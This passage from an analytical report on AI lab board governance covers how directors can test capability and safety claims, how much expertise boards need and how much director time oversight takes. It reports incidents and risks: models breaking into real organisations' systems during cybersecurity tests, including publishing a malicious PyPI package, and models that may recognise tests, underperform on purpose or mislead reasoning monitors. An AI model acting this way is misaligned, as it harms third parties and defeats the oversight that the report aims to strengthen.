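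There is less evidence that experts are more willing to act against management. Wang and colleagues reported that chief executives' dismissals depended more on performance at companies with many industry experts on the board. But there were only 70 forced dismissals, and the estimated effect of performance was nearly the same with many experts (−2.08) as with few (−1.88). Only the first estimate passed a lenient test of statistical significance, and only narrowly, which is weak evidence that the two groups differ. Masulis and colleagues found that having an expert on the board made a chief executive more likely to leave after poor returns, at least at companies that spent money on research, but they counted voluntary departures as well as dismissals.

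Masulis and colleagues also found that companies with more experts corrected their published accounts less often, but only where the chief executive had relatively little protection from removal. When the chief executive is secure, experts are presumably just as good at spotting suspicious figures but probably lack the power to act on them. Companies where the chief executive also chaired the board had fewer experts, so the boards overseeing the most powerful managers may be the least equipped to do so.

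*The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (2014) summarises a survey of 490 American hospitals, which suggests that boards can strengthen the incentive to act without changing their membership. Hospitals whose boards tied senior executives' evaluations to quality and safety had an average risk-adjusted mortality score of 6.6, compared with 7.6 elsewhere. Hospitals that reported corrective action after harmful events to the board did no better on mortality than those that didn't. These are only correlations, and the boards that judged executives on safety may have cared more about it to begin with. But a lab's board could do the same by judging its chief executive partly on whether past safety claims proved true.

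## What must directors understand to test a capability or safety claim?

When management tells the board that a new model does not cross the company's danger threshold, directors can find out how much of the claim rests on evidence and how much on judgment, if they know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a poor one. They cannot repeat the tests, and few would know how to run one. Anthropic published enough in 2026 to try such questions on two real examples, a claim about biological weapons and a set of cybersecurity tests that went wrong.

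### A claim about biological weapons

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stayed below the company's higher biology threshold. Mythos shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, but organisations must apply to use Mythos.

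A director first needs to know which threshold management is talking about. Anthropic described two in its system card (the report on tests and risks that a lab publishes with a model) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether its recent models have crossed CB-1, so it treats them as if they have. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. So a model described as "below the threshold" may only be below CB-2, and may still be dangerous enough to need filters and restricted access.

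Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. In a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz pointed out that the new threshold depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes. For instance, a model might let ordinary biologists succeed through thousands of cheap experiments, without rare insight. Directors should ask who proposed the new wording and whether any existing model would have crossed the old threshold.

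Directors should next ask about the tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some results from the new model's system card. Teams had 16 hours to work on a technical problem with the model's help, and experts graded their reports. Some of the results are reassuring. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. But graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in time without the model. These are only opinions about what would have happened, so a comparison group working without the model would be better evidence.

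The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's own abilities. A score of 3 out of 10 might therefore reflect either the model's limits or software problems that an attacker with six months could fix.

Directors who look only at scores are most likely to overlook how hard the testers tried. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran much of the biology testing on an earlier version without safety training, because the ordinary model kept refusing to help. Even that version sometimes refused or did badly on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A director should ask which version the testers used, what tools it had, how long they spent, and whether scores were still rising as effort increased, which would mean they had not reached the model's limit.

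Averages can also hide disagreement. When experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped with dangerous work, two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. The third may have asked poor questions, or the other two may have been generous. Directors who saw only a typical score would not know there was a disagreement to explain.

One test of Mythos 5.1 even seems to suggest the opposite. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group, its partner in the exercise, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise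 in this scenario.

That sounds alarming because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, but the specialists were not world leaders, and they noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model missed. Anthropic put more weight on the model's poor strategic judgment, its lack of new ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only experts catch. Anthropic's judgment is probably right, but a director who heard only "below the threshold" would not know that the conclusion had required one.

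### What would have changed the answer?

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He calls such decisions ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually turn out well. He also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 notes that the model had not improved on several weaknesses the company considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. A model without those weaknesses would presumably cross the CB-2 threshold. But weaknesses such as poor judgment fade gradually, and nobody has published how good a model's judgment would have to be to cross it.

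Before testing starts, a board could ask management to write down some results that would count as crossing a capability threshold, such as a team of non-specialists producing a plan that graders score at 7 out of 10. Management might still have good reasons to disregard such a result, but it would have to explain them to the directors instead of deciding afterwards that 7 was not high enough.

A numerical estimate may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. When an estimate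 is this uncertain and this close to the threshold, directors should hear the whole range, because it can honestly be described as either "below 2" or "quite possibly above 2".

Tests can also stop being informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score so near the top that further improvement would hardly show. If management reports that a new model did no better than the last one, directors should check that the test left room for a higher score.

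### What does a clean result prove?

Safety claims often take the form "we tried this 300 times and nothing went wrong". This sounds like strong evidence, and for many purposes it is. But suppose the safeguard really fails 1% of the time. The chance of 300 clean trials in a row is then

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the trials rule out failure rates above roughly 1% and nothing lower. At that rate, a million uses would bring 10,000 failures. In general, the highest rate p that n clean trials leave open solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n is close to 3 ÷ n.

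| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still open | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, even zero. Directors can decide whether the limit is low enough by considering how much harm a failure would do. A 1% failure rate is tolerable when the failure is a rude answer, but not when it is usable help with a pathogen.

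The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers took ten ideas for getting round a safeguard and reworded each one 30 times, they ran 300 trials but may have learned little more than they would have from ten. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The calculation further assumes that testers notice every failure. If the person or program marking the results misses half the failures, the limit for 300 trials rises from 1% to 2%.

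Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A director who hears a failure rate should ask whether it is for a single attempt or for an attacker who keeps trying.

It is even harder to show that a model lacks a capability, because 300 failures may only mean that nobody found the right approach. A single success is enough to prove that the model can do something at least sometimes.

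### When a model recognises a test

All of this arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But a model that recognises a test could behave unusually well, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

Imagine a model that misbehaves 1% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of trials. They would have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 trials, compared with 5% if the model could not recognise tests. In the review of the August report, Mowshowitz argued that test awareness undermines evidence about a model's behaviour most when the model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, because a well-aligned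 model would be unlikely to behave differently when it recognised a test.

Directors can ask how often the model mentioned being tested, what happened when testers made the situation more realistic, and whether the results match what monitoring shows in ordinary use. They should be wary if the only evidence is what the model wrote about its own situation, because Anthropic relied on such evidence in July 2026 and later had to change its account.

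### The open connection

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the test environment, had known. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

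In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database.

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated it that way. Anthropic took a harsher view in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the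 same computer outputs one at a time were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in a group of transcripts that the first search had missed. A much larger search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

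The company's first account of the cause was wrong and its first count was too low, even though it was investigating itself in earnest and publishing the results. Anyone briefing the board on July 30 would have repeated both mistakes in good faith.

Random checks would have been unlikely to help. The three original incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 300 runs chosen at random would have had a little over a 1% chance of finding any of the six. But in a later imitation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The failure rate could therefore be very low across all tests but very high in one kind of situation. None of Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity exercises had tested that kind of situation, which combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

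The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions roughly 30% of the time in the imitation, and only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate looks like progress, but it is hard to know what the models would do on the real internet.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case because the reasoning led it to classify the case as having no real stakes. A director told that a safety case has several layers should ask whether the same false statement could get past more than one of them.

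Another incident suggests that the misconfiguration does not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Some safety claims fail because the safeguard is not switched on. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Testing how well the filters worked could not have revealed that they were off. Directors can usefully ask "How do you know?" both here and about the open connection. "We tried to reach the internet from inside last week and couldn't"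 is a much better answer than "We configured it that way."

### What every director needs to know

Directors can ask the basic questions about a test without knowing how to train a model. Everyone on the board should know that a model may have an ability that testers failed to draw out, that a test with no failures does not rule out some rate of failure, and that a result applies to the version, tools and situations that testers used. Most people could learn this in a few days from worked examples, and could then read a safety report with some skepticism.

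Directors should also be wary of adjectives used to rate risk. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos 5 rated alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text, until Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The error was harmless because the summary gave the higher risk rating, but a director who had read only the summary would have had the wrong one. It is also unclear how likely a catastrophe must be before its risk is no longer "low".

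Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He presented these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model, but they can still reveal disagreements that a word like "low" would hide. Two directors could both call the risk low, even if one accepts the 4% figure and the other thinks it far too high.

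It is hard to measure how many directors already have this knowledge. In *Governance of AI*, a Deloitte survey of nearly 700 directors and executives in early 2025, about two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous round. The survey is old for such a fast-moving subject, and it mostly concerns companies that use AI, whose directors need to know, for example, whether a chatbot might leak customers' data. A director who can assess that risk may still not know how to judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

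Surveys like this also ask people to rate their own boards, and those ratings may be unreliable. In Lowry and colleagues' interviews on cybersecurity, the directors without expertise were the least likely to think it mattered. A lab would learn more by giving its directors a past system card and asking them to find the weak points.

### What a few directors must know

Some questions need a specialist, and the two cases call on four different fields.

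| Field | What the specialist can judge | Where it mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and evaluation | Whether testers got the best out of a model, and whether it may have recognised the test | Relying on Mythos 5's written reasoning to explain its attacks |
| Security | Whether test environments are sealed, and whether logs would reveal a breach | The open internet connection |
| Biology | Whether a gap in a plan would stop a real attacker or only slow one down | The feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 |
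| Risk analysis | How uncertain an estimate is, and whether several safeguards could fail together | The monitor that believed the model's reasoning |

Expertise in machine learning, biology and security overlaps less than it seems to. A machine learning researcher may not know whether a missing laboratory step is a serious obstacle, and a biologist may not realise that a model performed poorly because a tool was badly designed. Even security covers different skills, since someone who has run a large intelligence agency may not have configured a test environment in decades.

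OpenAI's foundation covers the first field well, with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, and partly covers the second, with Paul Nakasone. Anthropic's board has no outsider who covers model evaluation. Vas Narasimhan's experience is the closest to biology, but developing a drug is quite different from working out what stops people from building a weapon. Neither company's board includes anyone known mainly for work on biological weapons.

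### Why one expert is not enough

When a board has a single expert, the other directors tend to wait for that person's opinion. This is sensible for each of them, because the expert is more likely to be right, but it means the expert effectively decides for the whole board. Almandoz and Tilcsik found signs of this at American banks, where some directors deferred to the bankers among them. On a lab's board, an expert who likes the managers or is having a bad month could decide a release without anyone noticing.

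Two experts make mistakes easier to see. Suppose each expert correctly classifies 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. With one expert, the board clears 20% of dangerous models. With two, if it goes ahead only when both judge a model safe, it clears 4%, but it also delays 36% of safe models instead of 20%. A board responsible for protecting the lab's mission should usually accept the extra delays.

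Availability is a separate reason. An expert may be ill, abroad, or barred from a decision by a conflict of interest. If this happens for one decision in five, a board with one expert has expertise available 80% of the time. With two whose absences are independent, at least one is available for

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

of decisions. However, both are present for only 64%, so for about a third of decisions the board would be back to one opinion or none. A third expert raises the chance of having at least two present to about 90%.

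Independent expertise is hard to get. Two former employees of the same lab might both have to withdraw from the same decision, so the second would add no coverage. They may also have learned the same habits, trust the same tests and be friends with the same researchers. A lab would do better to choose experts who trained in different places and have publicly disagreed about something important. Christiano's estimate of the danger is useful for the same reason. Someone who gives a 15% risk of catastrophe within three years may see more danger in ambiguous results than a colleague who gives 1%, and the board should hear them argue about those results.

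Two experts in each of four fields would fill eight seats on a board of nine. But four directors who each covered two of the fields could provide the same depth, leaving five seats for people who understand law, finance, public policy and how to run a large organisation. Experts in both evaluation and statistics are fairly common, but a biologist who also understands computer security would be much harder to find.

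### Can lay directors cross-examine the experts?

Many directors would say they don't need any of this expertise themselves. Judges and juries decide cases about DNA or aircraft design by listening to experts and testing what they say. Likewise, a sensible director can notice an evasive answer, put the same question to two people separately, or ask who gains from the release. Outsiders may even ask better questions than specialists, who no longer notice their field's assumptions.

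A director needed no technical training to ask how Anthropic knew that its tests were sealed off. If someone had insisted on a demonstration, it might have revealed the open connection months earlier. A board full of researchers might have assumed that somebody had checked.

But courts support cross-examination in ways that boardrooms usually don't. Each side can bring its own expert, lawyers can demand documents, and the questioner has often had weeks of help from a specialist. A lab's directors normally hear from people management employs, about evidence management selected.

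Questioning management also reveals only what management knows. Suppose that in early August 2026 a lay director had asked whether Mythos 5 realised it was attacking real systems. Management could have answered honestly that the model had considered the possibility and concluded that it was in a simulation, and could have shown the director the model's written reasoning. The director would have needed some knowledge of language models to see that this answer might be incomplete, because a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour, and to ask for the experiments that later changed Anthropic's view.

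In biology tests, Mythos 5.1 tended to give optimistic plans and reassurances that practical obstacles were not a problem, then revise the plans readily when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, and those who didn't carried the errors into their work. A lay director listening to a manager's confident presentation is in much the same position as the users who didn't know how to challenge the model.

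Lay directors become good judges of a claim when experts disagree about it in front of them. They can ask each expert to state the other's best argument, say what evidence would change their own mind, and describe how their past predictions turned out. This works only if at least one expert is independent of management and has seen the raw results.

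## How much time does oversight take?

Directors usually have another job, which limits the time they have to read raw test results or hear two experts argue about them. Surveys and tax filings show roughly how many hours directors spend on board work, and economists have studied what boards lose when directors have too little time.

### Hours per year

In 1992 Lipton and Lorsch, the lawyer and the professor who wanted smaller boards, proposed that directors give each company a little over 100 hours a year. Directors now report much more. In an undated survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, they averaged 278 hours a year on their most complex board, including preparation and travel. Directors of public companies averaged 321 hours, and those of private companies 150. Only 95 people answered the follow-up questions behind these averages, and directors may well overstate their hours.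 *Time Commitment*, by another recruitment firm, Egon Zehnder, gives a similar range. Most of its respondents put a director's work at 20 to 40 days a year and a chair's at 40 to 60.

Committee work takes up much of this time. In Spencer Stuart's survey, 43% of public company directors who answered the question on audit committees spent at least six hours a month on that work, or 72 hours a year. The standards for a lab's safety committee are less settled than those for an audit committee, so its members probably need at least as much time.

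American nonprofits have to tell the tax authorities how many hours their directors work. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists an average of five hours a week, or 260 hours a year, for each of its eight outside directors, including Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The identical round figures look more like estimates than records.

Those hours now cover more work. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with holdings worth $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report on the next year's filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its directors now oversee the largest charity in the US as well as an AI company. If they still work five hours a week, some of that time must go to grants for disease research. Anthropic isn't a nonprofit and doesn't file this form,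 so there is no comparable figure for its directors.

Bank directors face firmer expectations. David Walker's 2009 review of British bank governance advised major banks to expect at least 30 to 36 days a year from outside directors and about two-thirds of the chair's working time. European Union law usually limits directors of significant banks to one executive post plus two outside directorships, or to four outside directorships. But the law's limit doesn't cover hours, and a lab that followed it could still appoint someone who runs another company full time.

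### What overloaded boards miss

Fich and Shivdasani (2004), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They counted outside directors as busy if they sat on three or more public company boards, and a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors were. About a fifth of the boards were busy by this definition.

In the study's turnover test, a 50% fall in return on assets relative to the industry raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal by 3.5 percentage points if the board was not busy, but by only 0.6 points if it was. Boards forced out about 2% of chief executives in a typical year. Among boards with a majority of outsiders, the increase was 6.9 points if the board was not busy and 1.5 points if it was. The version published in 2006 reported that independent but busy boards responded to poor results no differently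 from boards dominated by insiders. A lab that recruits independent directors could therefore lose most of the benefit if they have too little time.

The study includes only 58 forced dismissals, and its estimates of financial harm are modest. Companies with busy boards had a market value about 4% lower relative to book value and a return on assets 0.24 percentage points lower. The relation with market value also disappeared when the researchers used the average number of board seats instead of their cut-off. This could mean that a board copes until about half its outside directors are overloaded, or that the result arose by chance from the cut-off they chose.

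Busy directors were also more likely than others to leave after poor results. They may want to protect their reputations or have better uses for their time. If a lab's busiest directors resigned after a serious incident, the lab would lose people who remembered what management had told them beforehand, just when it needed them.

Busy directors differ from others in many ways besides their workload, and companies compete for the best directors. Hauser's *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* uses mergers to separate the effects of workload from those of talent. When one company buys another, most of the acquired company's directors lose their seats. Many of them also sit on the boards of unrelated companies. Those companies keep the same directors, who now have more time.

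Hauser found that after a director lost one such seat, return on assets at their remaining companies rose by about 0.3%, equivalent to nearly $6 million in operating income for the median company. The gains were larger when the lost seat had been far away, perhaps because the director had been spending days travelling to it. Directors who lost a seat were also about 4% more likely to join a committee on each remaining board. Failed takeover bids, which freed nobody's time, had no such effect. *Busy directors and firm performance* (Daniliuc, Li and Wee, 2021) repeated the study with more data and confirmed the gains. The gains were larger in that study when the acquired company was in a different industry, presumably because the reading for one board had been little help with the other.

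This is the best evidence that time itself matters, but it is evidence about profit. Hauser also warns that it doesn't justify limits on board seats, because the study did not measure what companies gain from sharing skilled directors. The narrower lesson for a lab is that even good directors do more for a board when they have less to do elsewhere. The finding about different industries is also relevant, because labs' outside directors mostly work in fields such as banking and medicine.

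### When something else comes up

The time a director has for board work can change within a year. Masulis and Zhang (2017), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, looked for events that would distract a director, such as a serious illness, a major award, or a merger or financial crisis at another company where the director had an important role. In their sample of S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013, such events distracted 21.9% of independent directors in a typical year.

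When the share of distracted directors was one standard deviation higher, return on assets was 2.9% lower for the median company, and the logarithm of Tobin's Q was 3.8% lower. Accounting quality fell mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee. There was no significant effect when the distracted directors were outsiders with ties to the company, who give advice but can't credibly monitor. This suggests the damage comes largely from weaker monitoring.

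Attendance records mostly wouldn't show that directors are distracted, since distracted directors were only 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. Most presumably still attended, but Masulis and Zhang argue that they had less time to gather their own information and so relied more on what management told them. On a lab's board, such a director would have little independent information to check a safety briefing against.

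Suppose a lab's safety committee has four members, and each has a 21.9% chance of being distracted in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is distracted is

1 − 0.781⁴ ≈ 0.63

or 63%, and the chance that two or more are is about 21%. A committee that needs everyone's full attention will therefore fall short in most years.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the events that most require a lab's board to act could keep its directors busy elsewhere. If an AI model attacked banks, OpenAI's board would have to meet urgently, but two of its members, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run banks and would have their own emergency to handle. A pandemic would similarly occupy Vas Narasimhan, the Anthropic director who runs a drug company.

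### The case for busy directors

Some research has found no harm from busy directors. *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003) examined 3,190 American companies and found no evidence that directors with several board seats in 1995 hurt their companies' market value two years later. It also compared 133 companies sued for securities fraud with similar companies that weren't, and found no relation between busy directors and the lawsuits.

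Busy directors did not avoid committee work either. At the largest companies, directors with three or more board seats served on an average of 1.69 committees, compared with 1.39 for other outside directors, and their committees met more often. But Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how hard anyone worked, and a director can serve on a committee without reading its papers.

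The two sides also disagree about how investors react. Ferris and colleagues found that share prices rose by about 2.1% when a company with no busy directors appointed its first one. Fich and Shivdasani pointed out that the same data implied a fall of about 1.2% when a company that already had a busy director added another. Both findings could be right, because one busy director may bring useful experience while a board full of them lacks the time to read what it needs to. Hauser's study deserves more weight than either because it used mergers that changed directors' workloads without changing who sat on the board.

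Directors with many other commitments may be especially useful to young companies. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, found that such directors tended to raise the value of companies that had recently gone public, which need advice and contacts more than mature companies do. Anthropic has just gone public, so its investors might benefit from busy directors. But this benefit comes from advice, and it doesn't help a board whose main job is to find out whether management's safety claims are true.

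Directors who spend more time monitoring also have less time to advise. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) examined boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor results, and their companies had less excess pay and less earnings manipulation. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and produced less innovation. An ordinary company might reasonably reject this trade-off. A board meant to protect a lab's mission should be more willing to accept it, because the lab can buy strategic advice from consultants but can't hire anyone else to overrule the chief executive.

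None of these studies measures the labs' problem exactly. Most count seats on public company boards, so they would class a retired executive with three seats as busy, but not a director with one outside seat who runs a bank full-time. Fich and Shivdasani also tried counting retired directors as busy only if they had six or more seats, and the estimated harm hardly changed. The usual definition may make the labs' boards look less overloaded than they are, since so many of their outside directors have another full-time job.

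### Six hours per release

Suppose a director gives a lab 250 hours a year, close to both the survey averages and OpenAI's tax filing. The rest of the board's work, such as accounts, pay, strategy, lawsuits and acquisitions, takes three-quarters of that time. This leaves 62.5 hours for safety. If the lab makes ten major releases a year, the director has

250 × 0.25 ÷ 10 = 6.25 hours

for each one. That has to cover reading the safety report, questioning staff, meeting the other directors and deciding. If the report is 200 pages long and the director reads a page every two minutes, reading it takes six hours and 40 minutes, so the time runs out before the first question.

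Ten releases a year is realistic. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026, a rate of about 12 a year, not counting smaller models. That autumn, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, counted four Google releases in seven weeks. At that rate, a lab would release about 30 models a year, and a part-time director would have roughly two hours for each.

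| Director | Hours a year | Share spent on safety | Hours per release, at 10 a year | Hours per release, at 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the 1992 advice | 100 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Typical part-time director | 250 | 25% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Part-time, mostly on the safety committee | 250 | 60% | 15 | 5 |
| Full-time safety director | 2,000 | 80% | 160 | 53 |

Even these figures are generous, because they leave no safety time for incidents, for models that the lab uses only internally, or for changes to the safety policy. OpenAI's board faced all of these in the summer of 2026. In the 27 days between the company's warning that Astra might be Critical and the model's release, a director working five hours a week would have spent about 19 hours on all board business, including the attack on Hugging Face. Directors can work longer in an emergency, and some probably did, but a director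 who also runs a bank can't suddenly find 40 hours a week.

A board could spend less time on routine releases and more on the others. If a director spent two hours on each of eight routine releases, there would be about 23 hours for each of the other two, enough to read the report and question several testers. The board would need its own rule for deciding which releases are routine, because management would naturally suggest that a small update to an existing model needs little attention, and such updates can have serious problems. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI scrapped for doing badly on alignment tests, was an update of this kind. The rule could, for example, give the full 23 hours to any model that scores noticeably higher on a dangerous capability or behaves worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The board could also pick one supposedly routine release at random each year and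 examine it just as closely.

Directors can divide the work too. Four safety committee members with 15 hours each have 60 hours between them for a release. But if all four read the same 200-page report, they spend nearly 27 of those hours learning the same things. It would be better for all four to read a short summary and each investigate one part in depth, provided at least two examine the most important claim. OpenAI's safety committee could do more with its members' hours if it had staff, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has any.

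### Would full-time directors be better?

A lab could also buy more of its directors' time. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's tax filings, OpenAI's outside directors received nothing in 2023 and up to about $144,000 each in 2024. Three received $140,000, or about $540 an hour if they worked 260 hours. At that rate, a director working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $1.1 million.

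| Arrangement | Total hours a year | Cost at OpenAI's 2024 rate | Main threat to independence | Who could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part-time director | 260 | $140,000 | Ties through another job | Almost anyone with a few free hours a week |
| One full-time chair | 2,000 | $1.1 million | Reliance on the lab for income | Someone willing to leave a career |
| Four full-time safety directors | 8,000 | $4.3 million | The same, for a whole group | Four such people, in different fields |

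A lack of money clearly isn't what keeps directors from spending more time on oversight. Four full-time directors would cost the OpenAI Foundation less than 0.003% of the value of its holdings at the end of 2025. *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026), from NACD, an American association of directors, also reported that median pay rose only 3% in 2025 even though directors' responsibilities grew.

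Independence is a more serious concern. A full-time director who falls out with management could lose their whole income, while a part-time director would lose a $140,000 fee but still have a main job. Full-time directors would also see the same executives every day and might help shape a release plan they later had to judge. Managers might tell them less too, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts.

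On the other hand, full-time directors would have no outside employer that buys the lab's models or competes with it. A lab could protect them from management by giving them a single fixed term of, say, four years, with pay that nobody can cut, no shares, and a ban on working for the lab afterwards. It also matters who pays them. OpenAI's 2024 filing shows that organisations related to the nonprofit paid its outside directors, while the nonprofit paid them nothing. That may have been sensible when the nonprofit had $14 million, but the foundation could now easily pay its directors itself.

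American accounting has a partial precedent for full-time oversight. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a five-member board to oversee the auditors of public companies and required all five members to work full time, with no other job. Lawmakers evidently thought that checking technical work was too demanding, and too open to conflicts of interest, for people with other careers. But that board regulates many firms from outside, so its members don't have to work alongside the managers of a single company.

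Making the chair of the safety committee full-time would be a smaller change, close to what Walker recommended for the chairs of big banks. The chair could talk to testers between meetings, watch a test being set up, and notice when a reported result didn't match what staff had said the week before. In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and did not understand why. A director who was in the building most days would have been more likely to hear about it than one who came for meetings.

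But the other directors would then depend on the chair for most of what they knew. If the chair grew too fond of management, the board would be little better off than before and might be more confident. Two full-time safety directors with different backgrounds would reduce this risk for about $2.2 million a year, and the rest of the board could stay part-time. This seems a better use of money than hiring four, because the two could check each other without half the board becoming lab staff. No study has tested such a board. Hauser's results show that freeing some of a director's time helps, but not whether the 2,000th hour is nearly as useful as the 300th.

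Recruitment would probably be the hardest part of requiring directors to give up other work. Almost all chief executives would refuse, though a safety committee might not need them much. It would need researchers more, and the best of them can earn far more by building models. Kolter runs a university department and Paul Christiano kept his government post when he joined OpenAI's foundation, so this requirement could have left OpenAI without either of its machine learning experts. A lab might do better to offer a two-year appointment that academics could take as leave. Directors with a university job to return to would also have less to fear from losing the lab's salary.

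## What does the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive show about board composition?

Most research on boards is based on companies outside AI. The best-documented case from a frontier lab is OpenAI, where four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. He returned to the job within a week.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, an investor who had co-founded a rival lab; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. In a deposition excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), the director Helen Toner said Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding another expert in AI safety. He generally proposed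 people with a background in commercial startups instead.

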